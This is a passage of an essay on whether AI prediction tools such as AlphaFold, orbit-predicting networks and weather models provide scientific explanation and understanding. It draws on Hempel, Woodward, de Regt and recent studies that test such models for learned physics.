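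*Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, by Khosrowi and Finn, suggests a middle position. It argues that when archaeologists use AI to reconstruct destroyed artefacts, the outputs are at least higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence exists. Similarly, an AlphaFold prediction can be evidence that the known sequences and structures together favour a certain shape, even if no person could work out the argument from them.

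Several common uses of AlphaFold already follow Mizrahi's rule. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that many crystallographers now take their phases from a prediction, as Lupas's group did. The X-ray data then test the prediction, as long as the crystallographers guard against model bias. A biologist who uses a predicted shape to decide which amino acid to alter in an experiment also follows the rule. Researchers followed it too when they used an AlphaFold prediction to reanalyse the data behind one of the contest's NMR structures, since other measures of quality then favoured the revised structure.

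Drug discovery follows it only in part. Zakharova cites a 2023 project in which software designed molecules to fit AlphaFold's structure of an enzyme called CDK20, and chemists then tested selected molecules in the laboratory. They relied on the predicted structure without testing it. If a molecule binds, that is some evidence for the structure, but if none do, the chemists can't tell whether the problem was the structure or the molecules.

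Surveys of the whole database do not follow the rule. The TED catalogue, for instance, divides AlphaFold's predictions into compact units. When researchers count how many kinds of unit living things use, the predictions are their data, and no later experiment tests each one. Likewise, when a biologist drops a protein from a study because its predicted shape looks unsuitable, nobody will go back and check the prediction.

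A less obvious case arises within experimental work. X-ray maps are often blurred where part of a protein is flexible, and Terwilliger and colleagues suggest using AlphaFold's predictions as possible shapes for stretches that are not fully clear. The prediction is only a source of ideas if the map is clear enough for researchers to reject a wrong shape. But if the map is too blurred, the prediction is the only reason for drawing the chain one way rather than another, and a later user of the Protein Data Bank may mistake that stretch for a measurement.

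## What explanation and understanding require beyond prediction

If AlphaFold's confident predictions count as scientific knowledge, a biologist who relies on one knows what shape a protein has, but may have no idea why it has that shape. Most people feel that something is missing, but for much of the twentieth century the leading theory of explanation made it hard to say what was missing.

### Hempel, the barometer and the flagpole

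In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it. One takes some laws of nature (L), adds the conditions at the time (C), and shows that the event (E) follows:

L and C together imply E

Hempel held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know that the event happened. For example, we can explain why a pipe burst by pointing out that water expands when it freezes, the pipe was full and sealed, and the night was very cold. Somebody who knew all this the evening before could have used the same argument to predict the burst.

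The barometer is the standard objection to the view that deriving an event from a law and particular facts is enough to explain it. A barometer's reading falls sharply before a storm, regularly enough for a forecaster to treat the connection as a law. That law and a sharp fall this morning together imply a storm. The derivation gives a good forecast, but it doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both the fall in the reading and the storm.

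The flagpole makes a similar point with geometry. If a pole has height h and the Sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, the shadow has length

s = h / tan θ

A pole's height h and the sun's angle of elevation θ explain the length of the pole's shadow, s = h / tan θ. We can also rearrange the equation to compute the height from the shadow, h = s tan θ, but nobody thinks the pole is ten metres tall because its shadow is ten metres long.

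By 1965 Hempel was defending only half of the original claim. He still thought that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he left open whether every prediction could serve as an explanation, since small white spots inside the cheeks predict measles without explaining it. Michael Scriven used paresis, a late form of syphilis, to attack the half that Hempel still defended. Only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, and most of them never do, so syphilis seems to explain a case that no doctor could have predicted. Hempel replied that syphilis alone is only part of an explanation, which seems fair. The barometer is the more serious problem for anyone who hopes to get explanations from a prediction tool, because it shows that a reliable forecast can explain nothing.

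### What would change under intervention

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) argues that an explanation shows how an outcome would change if someone intervened on another factor. An intervention changes that factor and affects the outcome only through it. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand does not bring a storm. Adding a metre to a pole lengthens its shadow, but when the shadow grows because the Sun sinks, the pole stays the same length.

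A storm is likely when the barometer reads low, but setting the reading low by hand doesn't change the chance of a storm. A model trained on weather records learns from readings that nobody has tampered with. It could forecast very well by relying heavily on the barometer, but we couldn't infer from its success what would happen if we moved the needle.

On Woodward's account, a relation explains more when we can use it to answer more of these what-if questions. With Carnot's limit on heat engines, we can answer one for every pair of temperatures and every engine design. The interventions don't have to be possible in practice. Nobody can double the mass of the Sun, but we can use Newton's theory to work out how the planets would move if somebody did.

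### Being able to use a theory

An explanation can exist without anyone understanding it. Hempel did not think this mattered to philosophy, and regarded understanding as a subjective by-product of science. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) follows a later theory by Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, which treats understanding as a skill. On this view, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to them if they can "recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation.

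De Regt and Dieks illustrate this with gases. A student who knows only the formula pV = nRT can compute that a heated gas in a closed box will press harder on the walls. A physicist who thinks of the gas as moving molecules can tell this without computing, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. The physicist can also explain things the formula doesn't cover, such as why a gas leaks through a pinhole faster when it is hot.

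Whether a theory is intelligible depends on who is using it. Many of Newton's contemporaries found it absurd that the Sun could pull on a planet across empty space, but later physicists became comfortable with the idea. Intelligibility is more than a feeling, though, because an examiner can set a new problem and check whether someone gets the direction of the answer right. People can also be very skilled at using a false theory. De Regt therefore also requires the resulting explanation to be consistent and to fit the evidence, although an explanation can meet both conditions and still be wrong.

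### Ptolemy's epicycles

Ptolemy's astronomy, written in Alexandria in the second century, is the classic case of good prediction from a wrong explanation. Each planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels on a larger circle around the Earth. If the large circle has radius R and turns at speed ω, and the small one has radius r and turns at speed Ω, the planet's position at time t is roughly

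x = R cos ωt + r cos Ωt

y = R sin ωt + r sin Ωt

When the planet is on the near side of its epicycle, the two motions oppose each other. If rΩ is larger than Rω, the planet seems to go backwards for a while, as Mars does about every two years. Ptolemy also moved the Earth off centre and let the speeds vary. His system usually predicted planets' positions to within a degree or two, though the errors for Mars could be much larger. Astronomers used it for some 1,400 years. When the historian Owen Gingerich compared sixteenth-century tables, those based on Copernicus were not clearly better than those based on Ptolemy.

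Ptolemy's system fails Woodward's test because it can't correctly predict how Mars would move if the Sun were half as heavy. It also failed an unplanned transfer test in 1610, when Galileo saw that Venus went through a full set of phases. Ptolemy had fitted his circles to the planets' positions, and they predicted those positions well but the phases of Venus wrongly.

By De Regt's test, however, Ptolemy's followers had some understanding of the sky, although they were wrong about what moves and did not know why. An astronomer trained on epicycles could tell, correctly and without calculation, that Mars should be brightest when it moves backwards across the sky, because it is then nearest to us.

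Ptolemy's system contained a clue to the correct explanation of planetary motion. The line from the centre of an outer planet's epicycle to the planet is always parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun. Ptolemy had no reason for this, but Copernicus could explain it because on his view the epicycle is the Earth's yearly motion projected onto the planet. A good predictor may therefore contain part of an explanation that its users can't see, but somebody still has to find it.

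Epicycles have become a warning about flexible models. Norwood Russell Hanson showed in 1960 that enough epicycles can trace practically any path, so a good fit alone is weak evidence of what produces the motion. Ptolemy used only a few, whereas a neural network with millions of weights has far more freedom to fit data.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, think that AI for physics has repeated the history of physics in reverse. Early programs searched data for explicit equations, much as Kepler did. The most celebrated recent ones predict without equations, as ancient astronomers did when they forecast eclipses from cycles. They admit that the comparison is rough, and that Ptolemy did believe in principles, such as the perfection of circular motion.

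### Three questions about protein folding

Dill and MacCallum (2012), in *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*, divide the protein-folding problem into three questions: whether a computer can predict a protein's structure from its sequence, what physical code makes a sequence take that structure, and how proteins fold so fast. The question about the code concerns forces, and the question about speed concerns the route a protein takes as it folds.

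AlphaFold answers the question about structure, at least for proteins with a single stable shape. How it does so is a little like measuring a flagpole by its shadow. The pattern of paired changes in the related sequences is largely an effect of the structure, and AlphaFold works back from that effect. The inference is sound, but the pattern doesn't explain the shape, any more than the shadow explains the pole. (The comparison isn't perfect, since AlphaFold also has the protein's own sequence, which does determine the shape.)

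An explanation in terms of forces would start from energy. Folding lets amino acids attract one another and tucks the greasy ones away from water, but it costs the chain most of its freedom to move. These large contributions nearly cancel. What remains, the stability ΔG, is typically only 5 to 15 kilocalories per mole, and it fixes the ratio of folded to unfolded copies:

folded / unfolded = exp(ΔG / RT)

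Here T is the temperature and R is the gas constant. At room temperature, a stability of 5 gives about 4,600 folded copies for each unfolded one. If a mutation lowers the stability by 6, to −1, more than four in five copies are unfolded. The equation therefore explains how a single mutation can unfold most copies of a protein.

AlphaFold does not output ΔG, does not take temperature as an input, and often fails to detect mutations that destroy the fold. An account of the forces that fold a protein should cover what happens when the protein is heated or mutated. The weights might still encode something like these forces, but finding out would require experiments on the network.

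Dill and MacCallum report real progress, made without AlphaFold, in explaining how a protein chain reaches its final shape. Random thermal motion jostles the chain, and the changes that last tend to lower its energy and bring it closer to that shape. Levinthal's impossible search through 10³⁰⁰ shapes assumed that the chain tries them at random. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig and colleagues calculated that a modest energy penalty for each wrong local arrangement, a few times the energy of thermal motion, is enough to cut the folding time from longer than the age of the universe to something biologically reasonable.

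This account of folding has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to AlphaFold. It explains why proteins in general can fold quickly, and a student can reason with it, but nobody can use it alone to work out the shape of a particular protein. Simulations of the physical forces come closest to answering all three questions, and according to Dill and MacCallum, such simulations had accurately folded a few small proteins by 2012.

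Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, also concludes that AlphaFold solved a prediction problem but left open why proteins fold as they do and by what mechanism. The predicted shapes can still help explain other things, such as why a drug fails when a mutation changes the pocket where it binds.

### Whether opacity prevents understanding

Making AlphaFold transparent would not by itself supply the missing explanation. Any competent astronomer could follow every step of Ptolemy's system, yet it did not explain why the planets move as they do. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that transparency is mostly not necessary for understanding either. On Sullivan's view, the obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

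Sullivan starts with a model that the economist Thomas Schelling used to study why so many neighbourhoods are segregated. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind, and this repeats until no coin needs to move. The board ends up segregated, although every coin would have stayed put in a local minority. Whether the model explains real segregation depends on whether people move for this reason, not on whether one uses coins or a computer, or which coin moved when. Until surveys gave some evidence that people do, the model showed how segregation could arise, but not how it actually had.

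Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- A network that spots skin cancer from photographs can help doctors understand which moles need attention, because medicine already has strong evidence that a mole's appearance bears on cancer.
- The "deep patient" network, trained on the records of some 700,000 people, predicts 78 conditions. But it had trouble with ordinary diabetes, apparently because routine screening is a poor clue to who will develop it, so it seems to track doctors' decisions as well as disease.
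- A third network guessed from dating-site photographs whether people were gay. Given one gay and one straight man, with five pictures of each, it told them apart 91 per cent of the time. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones in the womb, although the network was partly picking up grooming and styles of photograph.

Since the opacity is the same and the understanding differs, Sullivan concludes that the link makes the difference.

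The comparison does show that the link matters, but it can't show what a less opaque network would have added, because all three are equally opaque. Critics also object to the analogy with Schelling's model, in which everyone knows the rule the coins follow and only unimportant details are hidden. In a trained network, the rule itself is hidden. Boge adds that people don't know what a neural network has extracted from the data either. Physicists had to test one network to discover that it relied on particle masses nobody had supplied.

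Another reply is that the link and the opacity can't be separated. To check whether the deep patient network follows causes of disease or merely doctors' habits, researchers have to find out which features it uses. That means looking inside it, or at least probing it from outside until it is less opaque. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with randomly shuffled labels, and the networks learned those labels almost perfectly. So the same kind of network can either find a pattern or memorise its training examples.

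Sullivan (2022) has since given opacity a larger role, arguing in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that when mistakes are costly, scientists need both stronger outside evidence and a more transparent model. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with Schelling's toy model and treats trained models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving its cause. Kepler's laws are the standard example, but Newton could read them, which is harder to do with an opaque model.

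AlphaFold is a good test of Sullivan's view because blind contests have firmly linked its outputs to real protein structures, yet nobody has learned from it why proteins fold. Sullivan can reply that some models have no explanatory question to answer, or that the link must be between the causes in the model and the causes in nature. The second reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up much of the original claim, because nobody can connect a network's internal causes to nature's without knowing what the internal causes are.

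### Microscope, muse and scientist

Krenn and colleagues asked how a computer could contribute to understanding in de Regt's sense. They reviewed the literature, collected stories from dozens of scientists, and proposed three roles a computer could play.

In the first role, the computer acts as a microscope, showing people things they can't observe in experiments. The paper's example is a simulation of the coronavirus's spike protein. It showed that the sugar molecules on the protein's surface have biological functions that differ between the open and closed forms of the spike. The simulation counts as contributing to understanding because biologists could then think differently about similar systems without simulating each one.

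Computers can also inspire scientists. Researchers used a computer to search for the crystal structures of ammonia under high pressure, expecting tightly packed NH₃ molecules, but found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a familiar idea from acid-base chemistry, and it became a general principle for matter under pressure.

In the last role the computer understands something itself. Krenn and colleagues found no example in 2022, and proposed a test modelled on Turing's. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a student, and a referee questions them both. If the referee can't tell the machine's explanations from a good human teacher's across a range of new situations, the machine understands the theory. This seems a sensible use of de Regt's criterion, though it won't persuade critics who think understanding requires consciousness.

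Krenn and colleagues classed AlphaFold as an oracle that had not directly provided understanding but might later help people reach it. AlphaFold, like the spike simulation they praised, shows biologists things they couldn't see, but the two differ in what people did with the results. In the first two roles that Krenn and colleagues describe for AI, understanding always comes from a person who generalises, so the same predicted structure may give one laboratory only an answer but help another to understand, as a microscope's image can.

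### Illusions of understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warn of three illusions that may affect scientists who rely on an AI tool. Scientists may believe that they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. They may believe that they are exploring every hypothesis worth testing, when they are exploring only those that suit the tool. And they may believe that the tool is neutral, although it reflects its training data and its makers.

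Messeri and Crockett fear that these illusions will hide the growth of scientific monocultures, in which one set of methods and questions crowds out the others and "we produce more but understand less". They don't think better models will solve this, because people are more likely to trust a convincing collaborator too much.

The illusion of depth fits AlphaFold well. Its detailed, coloured, rotating picture of a protein shows the result of folding and not its cause, but this is easy to forget because the picture looks like an explanation. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster around fewer subjects, which gives some support to the worry about breadth, though Sun and colleagues found that AlphaFold may have widened its own field.

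One answer is that these illusions are old. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding highly, then lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. The experiment also suggests that asking for an explanation can correct the illusion. A biologist who tries to say what would happen to the protein in hotter water, and can't, will soon notice the gap in their understanding.

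Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) give another answer in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, based on a comparison with simulations. Two decades ago, some astronomers dismissed colleagues who relied on simulations because they thought real theory meant solving equations by hand. Astronomers now accept simulations, having learned where they fail and how to check them. Ting and colleagues think opaque AI models may also become tools for "pragmatic understanding", the skill of using knowledge and tools to reliably reach scientific aims.

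The parallel is only partly encouraging. A simulation of a galaxy starts from gravity and the laws of gases, so astronomers can remove one of them and see what changes. There is no known way to do this with a network trained on pictures of galaxies. And if understanding is only skill in achieving scientific aims, then someone very good at running AlphaFold already understands proteins, which is close to the illusion of understanding that Messeri and Crockett describe.

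### Predictions that come with reasons

Some AI systems do give reasons for their results. The clearest cases are proofs, and one from October 2026 settled two questions in the theory of algorithms. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the obvious method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades of failing to find substantially faster methods, theorists had adopted the hypotheses that none exist, and used them to argue that many other problems were hard too.

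Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refute the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. They solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995. An internal research model at Anthropic found the core algorithm. An employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it produced the algorithm instead, with no human input along the way.

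The problem involves two collections of N sets each, all drawn from the same D items, where D is much smaller than N. The goal is to find how many items the two sets share in each of some N²/√D pairs. Checking those pairs one at a time takes about N²√D steps. Fast matrix multiplication finds the answers for all N² pairs at once in slightly more than N² steps. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than it would take to write down the answers for all N² pairs.

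It does this by adapting a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which breaks the calculation into a tree of smaller ones and adds up the results at the tips. The new version visits only the tips required for the wanted answers. Each answer depends on many tips but shares all but one of them with many other answers, so a limited set of answers requires only a limited set of tips. Theorists had already shown how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into problems of this kind, as evidence that such problems were hard. The same conversions now provide faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

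Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened what the model had found. They replaced its route from the original problems with known ones, improved the trade-offs, and added a version that answers questions not known in advance. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month. People can simplify and strengthen a result in this way only if they understand it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams can also explain where the method stops working, when D grows beyond about N^0.12, and why it needs a particular algebraic identity with few terms. They had tried similar ideas with other identities before, without success.

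The proof has almost no practical use. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent would cut the running time by less than 2 per cent even if each step took the same time, and the hidden constants are enormous. AlphaFold is nearly the opposite, since it gives millions of useful answers without explaining them.

A biologist who believes an AlphaFold prediction relies on AlphaFold's past accuracy, whereas a reader of the 3SUM proof can check the steps, whatever their source. Anthropic also had a model write the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. But a checked proof doesn't always explain why a result is true. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer work through well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians complained that they still didn't see why it was true. The 3SUM proof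 explains more because two experts rewrote it for people to follow.

A better AlphaFold might describe a folding mechanism in clear prose, but the description could still be false. Biologists would have to test it in a laboratory, whereas mathematicians can prove a theorem from its premises.

### Whether useful predictions need explaining

Some people think good predictions are enough. Andreas Osiander took this view in 1543, in an unsigned preface to Copernicus's book, where he wrote that an astronomer's hypotheses need not be true or even probable as long as the calculations agree with observation. Shalyt and colleagues describe a modern version common among AI developers, who judge a model by its accuracy and speed, not by whether it recovers the true mechanism. Experience supports this view, since methods that rely on large amounts of data and computing have often beaten methods built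 on human theories.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that surgeons used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and that doctors still prescribe lithium without one. If AI could find a cure years sooner, insisting on understanding it first would cause avoidable deaths.

The evidence for these treatments, however, goes beyond the predictive success of a barometer. Doctors gave lithium to some patients and not to others, so they know what happens when they intervene, even though they don't know why. This evidence supports repeating the intervention in similar patients. It helps much less with an untried drug or combination, which is where an explanation is most useful. Crystallographers who borrow phases from AlphaFold don't need to know why the protein folds, because their own data will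 show if the predicted shape is wrong. Someone who wants to design a mutation that keeps an enzyme working in hot water needs either a great many experiments or an account of the forces involved.

Shalyt and colleagues add that predictors do best where data are plentiful, while the deepest changes in physics have often begun where data were scarce or had been misinterpreted. They also cite Mario Bunge's argument that a theory which only connects inputs to outputs has nothing inside it that anyone can question or prove wrong. When a black-box predictor fails, its makers can retrain it, but the failure doesn't show them which idea was mistaken. When Mercury departed from its predicted orbit, physicists at least knew which theory to question.

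Heidari and Mohseni argue that understanding would still matter even if AI became better than people at every core task of science. They say a society that can't explain the tools it depends on can't notice when those tools go wrong or decide for itself what to do with them. They would still let doctors use an unexplained cure at once. The scientific record would list it as verified but not yet understood, and later research would give priority to explaining it. They admit that money spent on explaining a treatment that already works can't go towards finding the next one.

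## How to test whether a model contains an explanation

An explanation covers what would happen if conditions were different, so the obvious way to look for one in a prediction tool is to change the conditions. Planets make a good example. If a is a planet's distance from the Sun in Earth–Sun distances and T is the length of its year in Earth years, then for every planet of the Sun

T = √(a³)

Kepler published this rule in 1619. For Mars, at a = 1.524, it correctly gives an orbital period of 1.88 years. If astronomers found a planet at the same distance from a star with half the Sun's mass, a curve fitted only to the Sun's planets would wrongly give 1.88 years again, because it doesn't include the star's mass.

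Newton's law does have a place for it. A star of mass M pulls a planet of mass m with a force GMm/a², where G is a constant, and it takes a force of 4π²ma/T² to keep the planet on a circle. If we set these equal, m cancels. With M measured in Suns, we get

T = √(a³/M)

For the Sun, M is 1 and the two formulas are identical. For the lighter star, Newton's gives 2.66 years, which is correct.

Jupiter's moons provide a real version of this test. Io orbits Jupiter at 0.00282 times the Earth–Sun distance, and Jupiter has about 1/1047 of the Sun's mass. The Sun-only curve gives Io a period of 1.3 hours. Newton's law gives 1.77 days, which matches the observed period.

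Finding more planets around the Sun could not have distinguished the two formulas. A transfer test is useful only where the right explanation and a mere fit to the data give different answers. The test is also harder to run on a neural network than on a curve, because nobody can look at the weights and see that M is missing. Researchers therefore give trained models new tasks, feed them altered inputs, examine the signals in their inner layers, or try to turn what they have learned into a formula.

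### Orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned gravity. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, with stars from half to five times the Sun's mass, and recorded each as a sequence of positions. They trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position, much as a language model predicts the next word. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

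They then fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a small number of examples, to predict the force on each planet. This second task should be easy for anything that had worked out gravity. For the Sun's planets, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest badly. They repeated the test on 10,000 simulated solar systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the force law that the predictions implied. Five samples gave five different laws. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and left out distance.

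To check that the task was possible, Vafa and colleagues tried a very simple method that looked up the two most similar known cases by their true masses, positions and velocities. It led the same formula search to Newton's law every time. A planet's own mass cancels out of its orbit, so no one could work it out from the positions. To keep the test fair, they supplied two known forces for each test system, which left only the effect of distance to get right.

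The same team found a clue to what such networks learn instead. They trained other networks on records of the board game Othello, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently had exactly the same legal next moves as the real ones. The networks had apparently learned only enough about the board to predict the next move.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, replied that fine-tuning had damaged what it was supposed to measure. They froze an orbit-predicting network and fitted only a linear readout, a weighted sum of its inner signals. On 50 test sets from outside the training range, the readout's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces and a typical error of 24.5 per cent. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05 and the error 81.5 per cent. Fine-tuning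 had weakened the signals that tracked speed and distance, though those for mass remained. They blame the fine-tuning examples, in which the star always had the same mass.

They also found that fine-tuning can make a network look better than it is. One network predicted simulated supernovae poorly and, as expected, the linear readout failed to find the energy of the gas, with an error of about 140 per cent. Fine-tuning cut the error to 18 per cent because the network learned to estimate the energy during the test.

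This is a good reason to distrust fine-tuning as a test, but it doesn't fully answer the doubts about the orbit model. Vafa and colleagues' larger experiment, which used stars of many different masses, didn't produce a sensible law either. An error of a quarter is also too large for a law. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted contained Newton's 1/r², but it also had an extra function of distance and mass. A readout can show that a signal is present, but not that the network uses it to make predictions.

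Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had fed in the positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were no more alike than two distant ones. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added a little noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see. With only the last two, the network worked more like Newton, and a linear readout recovered the forces with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. With 100, it worked more like Kepler, and the readout recovered the forces less well, at about 0.9, but recovered the dimensions of the ellipse at 0.998.

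The second network predicted better, probably because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. So better prediction did not go with a better grip on the cause. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newton-like network could cope with situations unlike its training data. But even that network would probably fail the test with the lighter star. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives the next position as roughly

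r_next = 2r_now − r_before − GM r_now Δt²/|r_now|³

Two positions determine everything on the right side of the equation except M. Every orbit in Liu and colleagues' data was around a sun of the same mass, so the network could encode that mass in its weights. If another star pulled half as hard, the network's input would not show it.

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) did recover the force law from real data. They trained a neural network on 30 years of NASA's positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The network calculated an interaction between each pair of bodies and had one adjustable number for each body. It added up the interactions on a body and divided the total by that body's number to get its acceleration. They also required the interaction of A on B to be equal and opposite to that of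 B on A.

The researchers trained the network, then took out the part that calculated the interactions and ran symbolic regression on 500 of its outputs. The search tried more than a hundred million formulas and scored each by how much accuracy it gained for its added complexity. Newton's law of gravity scored highest. The formula's adjustable numbers corresponded to the masses of the bodies, with an average error of 9.1 per cent. After the researchers replaced that part of the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The largest errors were for bodies that hardly affect anything else, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network, and because it contains the masses explicitly, anyone can use it for another star.

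However, Lemos and colleagues built in a lot of physics. Dividing the force by each body's number applies Newton's second law, and making the interactions equal and opposite applies his third. They also assumed that gravity works the same way in every direction, and they say the method would not have worked without these assumptions. The result shows that a trained network can help people find a missing piece of a theory if they already know what sort of piece is missing. It's less clear that biologists could specify comparable assumptions for protein folding.

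### Proteins

The closest thing to a force law for a protein would be an energy function, which gives the lowest energy to the shape the chain actually takes. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, tested whether AlphaFold had learned one by withholding the related sequences it normally depends on. They used 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys, which are computer-made shapes ranging from nearly right to badly wrong. For each decoy, they gave AlphaFold the protein's own sequence and put the decoy in the input meant for known related structures. They scored the decoy by AlphaFold's confidence and by how closely its output matched the decoy.

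In early trials, AlphaFold was overconfident when the decoy came with a matching sequence, so the researchers blanked out the decoy's sequence and removed its side chains. The scores still ranked the decoys very well. Their average rank correlation with the decoys' true quality was 0.925, against 0.831 for the best specialised network and 0.760 for Rosetta, a well-known hand-designed energy function. Without a decoy or related sequences, AlphaFold's predictions for these proteins were poor.

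Roney and Ovchinnikov conclude that AlphaFold can recognise a good shape from the sequence alone but needs evolutionary information to narrow the search. This would make sense, since a protein has far too many possible shapes to search even with a perfect scoring rule. They supported this by using one copy of AlphaFold to propose shapes and another to score them, which clearly improved the prediction for 50 of 123 proteins.

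As they note, their "energy" is a score that is best near the real structure and generally rises with the probability of a shape, not the physical energy that determines how many copies of a protein unfold in hot water. Someone who had looked at thousands of real structures might also rank decoys well by how natural they look, without knowing anything about the forces. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* reports that AlphaFold's scores correlated with how strongly various floppy protein segments bind to a protein called LC8. But it also concludes that AlphaFold's learned energy function probably resembles nature's only near the minima, which are the stable shapes. Folding passes through shapes that are far from any minimum.

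The strongest evidence that models have not learned physics comes from changing the protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs predict the structure of a protein together with the small molecules that bind to it. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters et al., 2025) tested four such programs on CDK2, an enzyme that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. Positively charged side chains on the enzyme hold ATP's negatively charged phosphates in place. When the researchers replaced the amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, which has almost no side chain, all four programs still put ATP in the same place. When they filled the pocket with bulky amino acids instead, the programs often still favoured that place, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

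The archive contains many proteins with ATP in this sort of pocket, and the programs seem to have learned where ATP usually goes without learning what holds it there. However, a program that has to place an ATP molecule must put it somewhere, and it can indicate uncertainty only through a low confidence score.

*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) reports a broader version of this test, run on AlphaFold 3 with 200 proteins. The predicted shapes stayed the same after mutations to up to 40 per cent of the amino acids, including changes chosen to destabilise the protein, and after deletion of 10 per cent. Some of this stability is realistic, since distantly related proteins often share a shape with less than half their sequence in common, but evolution has already eliminated the changes that ruin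 the fold. Stronger evidence comes from proteins that laboratory experiments have shown to change shape after such mutations. AlphaFold 3 kept predicting the original shape for those too.

These failures are compatible with Roney and Ovchinnikov's result. The archive contains almost only proteins that fold. A network can learn from it which shape suits a sequence that folds, but it has very few examples for learning to recognise a sequence that won't fold.

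AlphaFold has not simply memorised whole shapes, though. Nielsen reports that when OpenFold, an open-source near-copy, was retrained from scratch without 95 per cent of the known types of fold, it still did about as well as the first AlphaFold, which had led the field two years before AlphaFold 2. Trained on only 1,000 structures chosen at random, it did slightly better, and with 10,000 it came close to the full version. This is a fairly demanding transfer test, but short helices and sheets, and the ways they pack together, occur in nearly every type of fold. The network could have learned these pieces from the remaining folds and used the related sequences to put them together.

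### Weather

Weather models suit this kind of test because meteorologists know the equations and what should happen. In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested Pangu-Weather, a model that Huawei had trained on past weather, on artificial situations. They started from an average state of the atmosphere and added one thing at a time: a steady source of heat in the tropics, a small disturbance in the jet stream, a mismatch between wind and pressure, or a weak seed for a hurricane.

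The model responded much as theory predicts. The heat set up the pattern of winds that textbooks describe, the disturbance grew into a storm with fronts, the mismatch spread out as waves, and the seed became a hurricane. These isolated cases were not in the model's training data, so the results are good evidence that it learned something about how the atmosphere responds when disturbed. However, the comparison was mostly about patterns, and the model could learn from many examples of tropical heating and growing storms in the weather record.

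Pangu-Weather did worse on a second test. In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow much faster than large ones because they first grow within thunderstorms and then spread to larger scales, so even nearly perfect measurements could not make forecasts useful much beyond two weeks. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig compared Pangu-Weather with a physics-based model. With errors as large as those in today's measurements, the two behaved similarly. With much smaller errors, Pangu-Weather missed the rapid early growth, and its results, taken at face value, would mean that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. This is probably because it learned from maps too coarse to show individual thunderstorms. Its daily forecasts are excellent, but it would mislead anyone who used it to decide whether better weather satellites are worth the money.

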